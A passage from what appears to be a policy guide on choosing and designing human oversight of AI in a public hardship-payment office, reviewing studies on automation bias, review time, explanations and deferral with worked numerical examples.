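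In experiments, people working with AI have mostly done better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences in standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is slightly harsh, because when two measured scores are close, the higher one is partly luck.

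In decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options, the human and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (effect size −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text, they performed better (0.19). The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but the creation result rested on only 34 effect sizes, too few to distinguish the gain from zero.

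Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. Combinations gained 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. In one of the studies, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but people who saw the AI's predictions reached only 69%. In the same study, people classified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the combination with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the arithmetic, because *q* measures that skill.

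This evidence suggests that showing officials a recommendation on every application would help the hardship office little, because the task is to make decisions and the AI is more accurate than the officials overall. Advice looks more promising for the hardship-clause applications, where the officials are more accurate than the AI.

Many of these experiments used older predictive models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap,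 so it may not have grown.

Two of the older findings changed. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations from the AI nor dividing the work made a significant difference, though only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance. In the newer studies, dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons, and explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. These analyses are exploratory. Experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing.

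AI agents also did most of the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, and an auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so its findings probably apply more to models from a year or two ago than to the newest ones.

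As a model gets better, it becomes harder for people to improve on its decisions. Suppose a new version raises the AI's accuracy in the hardship office to 92%. The official and the AI are now both right in 76% of applications, only the official in 4%, only the AI in 16% and neither in 4%. To beat the AI, officials must then pick the right side in more than 80% of disagreements, even though their own work is no worse than before. The office therefore needs a fresh sample after each major update.

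### A judge with and without a score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first hearings from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At each hearing, a judge either released an arrested person on a signature or required cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula, uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the judge saw in only some cases, chosen at random.

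Mistaken decisions were hard to identify because, when a judge requires bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released on a signature. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Randomisation partly solves it, because both groups of cases contain about the same share of people who would offend if released on a signature. If fewer people released this way offend in one group, the judge must have required bail from more of the people in that group who would have offended. The researchers can then also work out whether the number of unnecessary bail orders differs between the groups.

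The judge did respond to the score. In the 2024 preprint of the analysis, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge did not see it and in about 24% when the judge did. But the judge's error rate did not change significantly for any of the three risks. Following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary bail, and a large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge did not necessarily override the less accurate score in the right cases.

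The analysis covers one county and uses interim data. The scoring formula is much simpler than current AI, and the language model dates from 2024 at the latest, so neither result rules out better performance by today's systems. However, the small effect on judges also appears outside Dane County. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that judges frequently ignore such recommendations and that adopting the tools has therefore done little to reduce cash bail and detention. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

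The hardship office has its own selective labels problem at the selection stage. When the AI sends an application to the quick check, nobody learns what a full check would have found. The office can find out only by giving a random share of those applications a full check.

### Separate judgements instead of advice

An official and an AI can also judge the same case separately and let a fixed rule combine their answers. *Human-AI Ensembles* (Choudhary, 2023) describes averaging the answers when the task is an estimate and using rules such as voting or unanimity when it is a classification.

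When one official and one AI disagree, there is no majority, so the hardship office would need a rule for disagreements. It could let agreement stand and send the 2,500 disagreements to a second official. The threshold of 0.6 applies to her too. If she were right in 80% of these cases, joint accuracy would reach 90%. The 80% figure is optimistic, because applications on which the first official and the AI disagree are probably harder than average.

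Keeping human and AI judgements separate helps guard against automation bias. In a University of Washington experiment that HR Dive describes, 528 participants chose among equally qualified job candidates. Without AI, or with a neutral AI, they picked White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they largely adopted its preference. Their errors then overlapped with the AI's, and human review cannot correct errors that it repeats.

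In *How ensembling AI and public managers improves decision-making*, Keppeler, Borchert and colleagues (2025) argue that combining human and AI assessments suits the many public decisions in which neither people nor AI have a clear advantage. In their first study, they compared how public managers and AI assessed 695 real job candidates (an earlier preprint gave the number as 2,000) and found that combining the assessments may reduce ethnic bias. This evidence is exploratory and does not show whether the combination picked better employees.

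The second study, a survey experiment with 538 public managers, tested whether they would use such advice and found that they gave equal weight to advice from an AI and from a person. When the researchers reminded them that discrimination in hiring is unlawful, they may even have favoured the AI's advice, though the wording is more cautious in the published abstract than in the preprint. Managers may therefore be less reluctant to use AI advice than an office expects, although no real appointment depended on their answers.

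### Two published selection methods

Error rates do not settle the choice, because mistakes differ in their consequences. Two published methods can help an office to weigh the rest.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, use a scoring sheet to choose between modes in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024). They distinguish automation, augmentation (the AI informs and a person decides) and collaboration (the AI and a person go back and forth, building on each previous round). These correspond closely to the AI-led mode, strict oversight and shared decision-making.

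An analyst rates a task on 18 criteria, such as how much the cases vary, whether the work needs knowledge that nobody has written down, and whether workers are overloaded. An answer that favours automation scores 0, one that favours keeping a person involved scores 2, and one that favours collaboration scores 4. The analyst multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

The researchers tried the sheet on nine scientific tasks, using interviews with 24 experts. Photographing biological specimens scored 16 and looked suitable for automation. Five tasks scored between 24 and 30, which the researchers took to favour augmentation. The other three, including working out what a gene does, scored 35, which they took to favour collaboration. They defined these groups after seeing the scores and did not test whether any task went better in the recommended mode. The ratings were also uncertain,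 as two researchers gave opposite answers about 20% of the time and disagreed less sharply another 15% of the time.

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) proposes a matrix that rates a task's risk and complexity at three levels each, giving nine types of task. The AI works alone on simple, low-risk tasks and assists or collaborates on many of the others. On complex, high-risk tasks, a person leads and the AI takes an adversarial role, arguing against the person's decision. The preferences of the people involved can override the matrix.

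Afroogh and colleagues support their approach with other researchers' studies and with illustrations, but did not test whether organisations that use it make better decisions. They see no justification for people working entirely without AI, yet one of the studies they cite, by Dai and Singh, found that leaving AI out altogether sometimes gave better outcomes for patients at intermediate risk.

Both methods would probably keep the official in charge of refusing a hardship payment, but they may differ on selection. A team using the matrix could easily rate selection as simple and low-risk. The scoring sheet takes longer, but it includes the question of whether people need to know what happened in one task to do a later one, so it is more likely to reveal how selection affects the official's decision.

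Neither method compares the official's accuracy with the AI's. Irons and colleagues leave out the need to improve accuracy because it depends on what the AI can do. Afroogh and colleagues report that relative accuracy matters more than task type, but build the matrix without it. A total score can also hide a decisive objection. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that an ethical reason to keep a person involved may rule out full automation regardless of the other criteria. Both methods work better as checklists for the third step than as ways to make the whole choice.

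### Picking a mode for each stage

Accuracy gives wrongful grants and wrongful refusals equal weight, which few people in the hardship office would accept. Suppose that 600 of the AI's 1,500 mistakes are wrongful refusals and 900 are wrongful grants, while 300 of the officials' 2,000 mistakes are wrongful refusals and 1,700 are wrongful grants. If one wrongful refusal does as much harm as *w* wrongful grants, the AI's total harm is 900 + 600*w* and the officials' is 1,700 + 300*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is about 2.7, and at higher values the officials do less harm despite being less accurate.

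Ben-Michael and colleagues apply the same reasoning to bail, and prefer the judge to the score alone if unnecessary bail counts heavily enough. No experiment can supply the value of *w*, so someone with the authority to set it has to choose it, preferably before seeing which decision-maker it favours.

For the hardship office, the choices might come out like this:

| Stage | Harm from a mistake | Can someone undo it? | Discretion | Choice |
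|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | A complicated file gets ten minutes | Rarely, because nobody notices | Little | AI-led, with a full check of a random 5% of quick-check files |
| Gathering facts | A wrong figure affects every later stage | Easily, before the decision | Little | Shared |
| Recommendation | The official may follow bad advice | Yes, if she notices | Some | AI recommends on income; on hardship, only after the official has noted her view |
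| Grant below the income line | The office loses money | Partly | None | AI-led where a law authorises it |
| Refusal | The applicant may lose her home | Often too late | Much | Strict oversight, with the AI listing reasons to grant |
| Appeal | The office misses its last chance to correct itself | Only in court | Much | Officials alone |

Separating grants from refusals matters because an office that chooses one mode for both either has officials spend time on grants that follow directly from the by-law or lets the AI make refusals that need judgement.

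The number of applications determines whether the office has time for these choices. A full check of every application takes 10,000 hours. If the 3,000 hardship applications and the random 5% of the other 7,000 get a full hour each, and the rest get ten minutes, the total is about 4,460 hours. The office could use some of the time saved to phone applicants such as Mrs Brandt before it decides.

The office should also record what would change each choice. For selection, it might decide in advance that officials will take over the sorting if the random full checks overturn more than 3% of the quick-check results. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but an office that waits to set it until it has seen the results may be tempted to explain them away.

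### When the right answer is a matter of judgement

All these calculations assume the panel's answer is correct. That is reasonable for income, where most disputes can be settled by checking payslips, but less so for "serious hardship".

Suppose two equally experienced panels decide the same 3,000 hardship applications and agree on 80% of them. Where they disagree, any decision matches one panel and contradicts the other, so even an ideal official would agree with the two panels only 90% of the time on average. Some decisions that the office recorded as officials' mistakes may be ones another panel would have supported. A small difference in accuracy between officials and AI may only show whose decisions better fit the panel's outlook.

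A panel that shares the outlook of past officials tends to favour an AI that learned from their decisions. If those officials always treated reduced working hours as an ordinary risk of the job, the AI would refuse Mrs Brandt, a like-minded panel would agree, and the office would record the decision as correct. A larger sample would not reveal the problem. Whether reduced hours can amount to serious hardship is a question about what the by-law should protect, and somebody has to answer it and give reasons.

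The bail trial has a firmer standard, whether a released person commits a crime, but it covers only part of the judge's task. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that a judge must also weigh public safety against the burdens of detention. They leave aside other conditions a judge could impose, such as monitoring or drug tests, so release with strict monitoring counts as the same decision as release with none.

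An office may also have reason to keep a person deciding even where she is less accurate than the AI. Imai (2025), one of the trial's researchers, pointed out in a talk on the work that people may want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable. But the office can estimate from the sample that officials deciding the income applications alone would make 800 more mistakes a year than the AI.

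The panel's members may disagree about the hardship applications, so the office can record how often they do and report accuracy only for the applications on which they agree. For the rest, it can check whether the official had the relevant facts, treated similar applicants alike and gave reasons that an appeal body could examine.

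## Setting up strict human oversight

The hardship office wants an official to decide every refusal, with the AI only advising. Under that rule, the official could be a caseworker with an hour for the file or a temporary clerk with two minutes and an "approve" button. The office still has to decide who reviews cases, what the reviewer may do, how long she gets, when she sees the AI's advice, what explanation comes with it, and whether every case gets the same attention.

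### Who reviews

The office could give the work to the caseworkers who already handle hardship applications, or hire people only to check the AI's output. Dedicated checkers are easier to train and schedule, but the research on automation bias supports using caseworkers.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain why nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the studies that found it used crowd workers, who did tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts but gave them work unlike their own, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three had experts do a task from their own job, and these found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias also had experts doing their own work. (The groups that found bias add up to ten rather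 than nine, so the count is slightly off, but the pattern does not depend on one study.)

Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that the crowd workers had no reason to review the advice properly. If so, expertise alone won't ensure proper review at the hardship office. A caseworker who must clear 120 files a day and never learns the outcomes has much the same incentives as a crowd worker.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested citizens and civil servants in the Netherlands. Participants acted as school board members deciding which of three new teachers to let go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted performance with 95% accuracy. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and the others that consultants had. The lowest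 score never went to the teacher with the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose which to believe.

The second and third studies also varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. It was either typically Dutch or a common Moroccan one. This tested for selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes, including stereotypes. The table gives the share of participants who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score:

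| Study | Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count deference to an algorithm as automation bias only if people follow the algorithm more readily than a human expert. They found no automation bias by this definition, and the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than the human expert. Still, about one citizen in nine dismissed a teacher based on an algorithm's score that the written assessment contradicted.

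The evidence for selective adherence is weaker than the 12.3% suggests. The difference from 8.6% is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. Most of the difference came from the consultants' scores, where the share rose from 6.2% to 12.9%. With the algorithm's scores, it rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%. The study was too small to show whether the effect really differs between the two sources. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also cite Stevenson's 2018 study of courts in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants.

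The civil servants showed the opposite tendency, probably because of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. Employees checked the flagged claims by hand, and the data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the employees' investigations discriminated. The government resigned in January 2021, weeks before the survey. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination, though they accept that some participants may have given the answers that looked best to a panel with government ties. Either way, the result is weak evidence that officials are free of the bias in ordinary times.

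Participants in all three studies made a single decision, with the contradicting evidence shown in the next column. An official at work may be on her eightieth file, and she has to find the contradiction before she can weigh it. The hardship office can help by showing the payroll figure and the declared income side by side. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may defer more as they gain experience with systems that are usually right.

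### With what authority

An official under strict oversight must be able to override the AI, but offices differ on how freely. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018) quotes practitioners who had seen both extremes. In one national policing programme, helicopter pilots had to follow the model's directions, and they disliked losing the choice of where to fly. At a regional police department, the internal ethics committee advised staff to work down the model's list of vulnerable victims in order, but the department's analytics lead said that professional judgement always overrides the system. An officer given both instructions cannot easily tell whether skipping a name is sound judgement or a breach of the committee's advice.

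Requiring officials to follow an AI's advice makes decisions consistent and keeps the officials' own prejudices out of them. Officials who are free to override the AI can use facts it lacks, such as a landlord's letter. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether this freedom also stops an AI from discriminating.

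The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game that tested whether they repaid a loan. They trained AI models to predict the results from personal data. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left both out. Then 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. A third of the professionals decided alone, a third had advice from a fair AI and a third from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well the people they chose had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

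The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women over men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The fair AI did not remove the bias based on nationality.

Automation bias doesn't explain this, because participants often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following its advice. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups, so the AI's bias added to theirs.

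EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported, but whether oversight perpetuates discrimination depends on what it is compared with. Women did worse when people oversaw the generic AI than when people decided without AI, but Gaudeul and colleagues do not report how women would have fared if the generic AI had decided alone. Participants often departed from the AI's advice, so they probably reduced its bias towards men without removing it.

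In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals said they lacked guidance on when to override the AI. They also put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Officials who have the authority to override the AI therefore also need a written rule on when to use it. The hardship office might tell officials to override the AI when the file contains newer facts than the register, when the AI has ignored a document, or when refusal would threaten someone's home.

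The rule should also specify whose standard of fairness applies. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers are expected under Article 14 to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and asks whether they are bound by the AI provider's interpretation of fairness. If that question is unsettled, it is hard to show that an official was wrong to follow the AI system.

Paperwork can undermine human oversight if officials must justify overriding the AI but not agreeing with it, because agreeing is then the quickest way to get through a heavy caseload. Officials must give reasons for refusing an application anyway, so the office can ask them to write those reasons in their own words, whether or not the AI recommended refusal.

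### How much time per case

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites an extreme case of a human overseer having too little time to react. In 2018, a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its driver to take over, 0.2 seconds before the collision.

For the hardship office, the question is how many mistakes a review of a given length removes. Suppose officials review the AI's advice on all 10,000 applications. The AI is wrong on 1,500 and right on 8,500. Reviewers correct some of the 1,500, but they also reverse some advice that was right. If they wrongly reverse 5% of the correct advice, they add 425 errors. The result then depends on the share of the AI's errors that they catch:

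| Share of AI errors caught | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 375 | 425 | 1,550 |
| 28.3% | 425 | 425 | 1,500 |
| 40% | 600 | 425 | 1,325 |

Review breaks even when reviewers catch 425 of the 1,500 errors, or about 28%. If they catch only 25%, the office ends up with more mistakes than it would have without review. The catch rate is unlikely to go much above two-thirds, because in the office's sample, officials working alone would have got 500 of these 1,500 applications wrong.

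Reviewers who mostly correct wrongful refusals may be worth having even below 28%, if the office considers a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful grant.

If an upgrade raised the AI's accuracy to 92%, its errors would fall to 800. Reviewers who reversed 5% of its correct advice would add 460 errors, so the share of AI errors they must catch to break even would rise to 57.5%. If they still caught 40%, 940 errors would remain, compared with 800 without review.

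Reviewing 10,000 applications takes about 333 hours at two minutes each and 1,667 hours at ten. In a hypothetical case where reviewers catch 25% of errors in two minutes and 40% in ten, the shorter review would add a net 50 errors, while the longer one would remove a net 175, at about nine and a half hours per error removed. The office can measure its own catch rates by timing reviewers on files that include known wrong recommendations.

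Times from other kinds of work are a poor guide to how long a review should take. Malmqvist and Barber (2026), in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, describe an AI that helps UK planning officers fill in document details and black out personal information before publication. In a controlled test, it cut the median time per document from 65 to 35 seconds. An officer can recognise a phone number at a glance, but nobody can judge serious hardship that quickly. A ten-minute review can help an applicant like Mrs Brandt only if the official can set the file aside for a longer one.

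### Before or after the AI's advice

Seeing the AI's recommendation first saves an official time, because she can read the file with a particular question in mind. If she notes her own view first, she has to work through the whole file, but the AI's answer cannot shape that view. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming an opinion. In several studies they cite, people who formed a view and then checked it against the AI used the advice more appropriately and decided more accurately.

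A first opinion can also make people dismiss good advice. In *Just like I thought* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen asked 124 Dutch police officers to help seal off an area after a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. A mock AI, modelled on a system that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two locations. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which location officers would expect. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers would expect the one near the motorway, because robbers usually escape in fast cars. The researchers randomly assigned officers to see the AI recommend either the expected or the unexpected location, with or without an explanation.

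The officers completed 294 scenarios and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| Recommended location | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Expected | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted the expected recommendations more, by about 0.4 points in the statistical model. Each extra point of trust went with about 27% higher odds of following the advice. Even the unexpected recommendations scored above the midpoint of the trust scale, so Selten and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought. The experiment also had no correct answer, so it cannot show whether officers who distrusted the AI were catching its mistakes or ignoring good advice.

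Officials are more accurate than the AI on refusals under the hardship clause, so it is worth the time for them to note their own view before seeing the AI's result. If an official then disagrees with the AI, the office could ask her to write down the best evidence for the AI's result before she decides. That might stop her from simply defending her first view, but the office would have to test this.

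### What explanation the official sees

In the police experiment, explanations made no significant difference to trust. One explanation given to officers was that the AI had chosen a location "because suspects of robberies often flee via the highway", which most of them already knew. The estimate was imprecise, and Selten and colleagues accept that a larger study might find a small effect.

Increasing trust is a doubtful goal anyway. In a 2021 experiment by Van der Waa and others, cited by Selten and colleagues, explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect advice. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested several types of explanation for a predictive policing system on lay people and 12 retired Dutch police officers. No type helped them match their trust to the system's reliability. The group of officers was small, but the Joint Research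 Centre's much larger experiment is no more encouraging. Its participants saw how the AI had graded each characteristic, including gender, and the generic AI still influenced them.

The kind of explanation may matter more than whether one is given. A local explanation gives the reasons for one recommendation, while a global explanation describes how the system works in general and where it tends to fail. Ziadeh and Knoche report that experts get more from global explanations and need local ones less, because they can read the underlying data themselves. For example, the local explanation "income above the limit" only repeats what an official can see in Mrs Brandt's file, but a global explanation that the payroll register lags when working hours change helps her judge when to doubt the AI.

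The studies behind this advice disagree on whether global explanations reduce excessive trust or only add work. Ziadeh and Knoche think these explanations help most with predictions from tables of data and least where people can check the answer by reading a text. A hardship application contains both tables and text, so the office might show the note on the register for the income test and point to the relevant paragraph of the landlord's letter.

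### Every case or a sample

Strict oversight requires officials to check every refusal, because any they skipped would be AI-led decisions. The office can still choose how closely officials review different applications, and reviewing them all equally closely is wasteful.

The 7,000 applications that turn on income alone contain 400 of the AI's errors, and the 3,000 that raise the hardship clause contain 1,100. If reviewers catch 40% of the errors and wrongly reverse 5% of the correct advice in both groups, the results are:

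| | Income alone | Hardship clause |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 160 | 440 |
| Errors added | 330 | 95 |
| Change in errors | +170 | −345 |
| Break-even catch rate | 82.5% | 8.6% |

At ten minutes per application, reviewing only the hardship group takes 500 hours and leaves 1,155 errors in total, while reviewing every application takes 1,667 hours and leaves 1,325. In the income group, officials working alone would have correctly decided only 200 of the 400 applications the AI got wrong, so they have little chance of catching 82.5% of its errors.

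If the law still requires an official to decide the income refusals, the office can limit the added errors by restricting when she may override the AI on income. For example, if she may do so only when a document in the file supports her, and wrongful reversals fall to 1%, those reversals add 66 errors and the break-even point drops to 16.5%.

Reviewing a random sample mainly helps estimate the AI's error rate. Ten-minute reviews of 1,000 applications drawn at random from all 10,000 would remove only about 18 errors, but if the reviews were accurate, they would give the error rate to within about two percentage points. They can also catch faults in applications that nobody thought suspicious.

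Reviewing samples for months is hard on the reviewers. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight university tutors for three months as each checked at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. They found the work repetitive and could not see whether their corrections changed anything. The team had used those corrections to update the assistant only once. The tutors liked a filter that let them pick which conversations to review. A public office could offer a similar filter, but it should draw its random sample separately, because it cannot estimate the AI's overall error rate from cases that reviewers choose themselves.

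### Oversight or only a gate

Malmqvist and Barber's planning system takes no action until an officer confirms it. They see this as keeping the officer in charge, writing that "the system proposes and the planner disposes". Four UK planning authorities began piloting the system in autumn 2025.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Baum and Laux's causal test. If no decision can go out without the official's approval, she is part of the process that produces it. On this account, oversight comes from someone outside the process who can correct its results, so the official's approval is not evidence that anyone is overseeing the system.

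The planning system shows why the distinction matters. The AI lists the personal details it has found, and the officer confirms which ones to black out. In the controlled test, the AI found 97% of names and 92% of signatures. An officer could follow the process as designed, conscientiously confirming every item on the list, and still breach privacy by publishing the 8% of signatures the AI missed. She would notice them only if she read the document itself.

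But an officer who does read the document both decides the case and checks the AI. Under Baum and Laux's scheme, she is in the loop and so does not count as overseeing the system. That seems too strict when she has just caught the AI's mistake.

The hardship office can separate the two jobs. The caseworker decides each refusal, and a colleague with no caseload of her own checks past decisions for patterns, such as a run of refusals to people whose hours were cut. A single caseworker would probably not see that pattern, however carefully she read Mrs Brandt's file.

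### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or adopted laws, and found that they rest on the assumption, never properly tested, that people can oversee algorithms. In his reading, the vast majority of the research suggests that people cannot do so reliably.

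The harm arises because the rules let a government use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it, even if that person cannot catch its errors. Such oversight protects nobody, but it still makes the algorithm acceptable. With an official signing each decision, a tool can get approval from a city council that would otherwise have rejected it. When a decision goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the official, who in the hardship office would be a caseworker with four minutes per file.

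Green would let agencies use algorithms under human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Algorithms that violate fundamental rights would be prohibited even with human oversight.

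One objection to Green is that he reads the evidence too pessimistically. The Dutch participants mostly overrode a score that contradicted other evidence, and experts doing their own work show less automation bias than crowd workers. Selten and colleagues conclude that officials can correct faulty advice at least to some extent. These findings rebut the claim that people blindly follow machines, but they are weaker evidence against Green's main point, because officials also have to override the right cases. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overrode the AI very often, and its discrimination still affected their choices.

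Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects oversight with non-discrimination and also counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. An applicant may value an official who listens to her and answers for the decision, even if that official is no more accurate than the AI. Green's objection still applies if officials have no real influence, because they would then be answering for somebody else's decision.

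Oversight may also have often failed because organisations set it up badly. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* suggests that good oversight depends on whether overseers understand the system, can change the outcome, can keep their attention on the task and have a reason to care. A study of hurried crowd workers is weak evidence about caseworkers who meet all four conditions. But Green puts the burden of proof on the agency, and it is hard to see why an applicant should carry it instead. The Parliament Magazine's call for mandatory tests is consistent with Green's position.

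The hardship office could meet much of his demand by running a trial before launch. It would publish the share of the AI's errors that its reviewers caught and the share of correct advice that they reversed, then ask the city council to approve the system based on those figures. If reviewers reversed 5% of correct advice and caught only a quarter of the errors, the council would know that the reviewers who sign the letters were making the decisions less accurate.

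## Setting up shared decisions with feedback

If officials who review the AI's recommendations add more mistakes than they remove, the hardship office can change their role. Under strict oversight, they respond only to finished recommendations, and their corrections don't affect later ones. The office could instead have officials and the AI judge each application separately, divide the applications between officials and the AI, or use the AI to criticise officials' drafts. It could also retrain the AI on officials' corrections, which is the only one of these designs that changes the AI itself. The designs can be combined.

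### Separate judgements

The official and the AI judge each application without seeing each other's result. A second official decides the 2,500 applications a year on which they disagree.

The rule for combining the answers needs as much thought as the answers themselves. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* describes a test in which GPT-4, a language model, replaced one of two people who graded school essays, and the researchers added the two marks. The combined marks scored 0.478 for agreement with the original grades, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Adding the marks gives both graders equal weight, however good each one is. The researchers report no score for either grader alone, so the test can't show which of them lowered the agreement.

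This design records what officials think before the AI influences them, but it saves no reading time because an official still opens every file.

### Deferral

Deferral saves time by leaving some applications to the AI. For each application *x*, the office compares two expected losses, each being the probability of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. The AI passes the application to an official when

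*L*(AI, *x*) > *L*(official, *x*) + *c*

where *c* is the cost of the official's time.

Suppose the AI is about to refuse an application, and 10% of its refusals of this kind are wrong. Officials would get 5% of the same applications wrong. The office values the harm of a mistake here at €2,000 and an hour of an official's time at €50. The expected loss is €200 if the AI decides and €150 if an official does, including an hour of her time, so the application goes to her. If the AI is instead about to make a grant, with the same error rates but only €500 of harm from a mistake, the expected loss is €50 for the AI and €75 for the official, so the AI decides. The rule sends more refusals than grants to officials only because wrongful refusals do more harm.

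For a whole year, the result might look like this:

| | Applications | Right if the AI decides all | Right with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps | 6,000 | 5,700 (95%) | 5,700 (95%) |
| AI passes on | 4,000 | 2,800 (70%) | 3,120 (78%, by officials) |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,500 (85%) | 8,820 (88.2%) |

Officials add 320 correct results. If each deferred application takes an hour, each extra correct result takes 12.5 hours and costs €625. Deferring the whole group is therefore worthwhile only if an average mistake does more than €625 of harm. The office could improve on this by letting the AI decide the applications where an official is unlikely to do much better.

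Offices also have a limited number of officials. Fragiadakis and colleagues point to work by Alves and others (2024) that extends deferral to several experts with limits on their workload. If the hardship office has time for only 2,500 deferred applications, it should defer the 2,500 with the largest expected gain. This is the same as raising *c* until only that many applications are deferred.

The rule depends on two estimates that are easy to get wrong. The office needs to know how well officials do on each kind of application, since an application that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for them. The AI also needs to estimate its own error rate accurately. In a simulation in *Causal Responsibility Attribution*, a weak image model diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays and passed uncertain images to a stronger model, which stood in for a doctor. The combined system made 158 mistakes,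 156 of them on images that the weak model had diagnosed itself. The stronger model would have avoided 73 of those. No doctor took part, so the simulation doesn't measure how the system would perform in a hospital, but it shows how deferral fails when a model is confident in a wrong answer.

The research typology classes deferral as symbiotic, but the AI alone decides the 6,000 applications it does not pass to an official, so an EU office needs a law authorising those decisions. Mrs Brandt's application could easily be one of them, because a payroll record of €1,620 makes it look like a clear case.

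### The AI as critic

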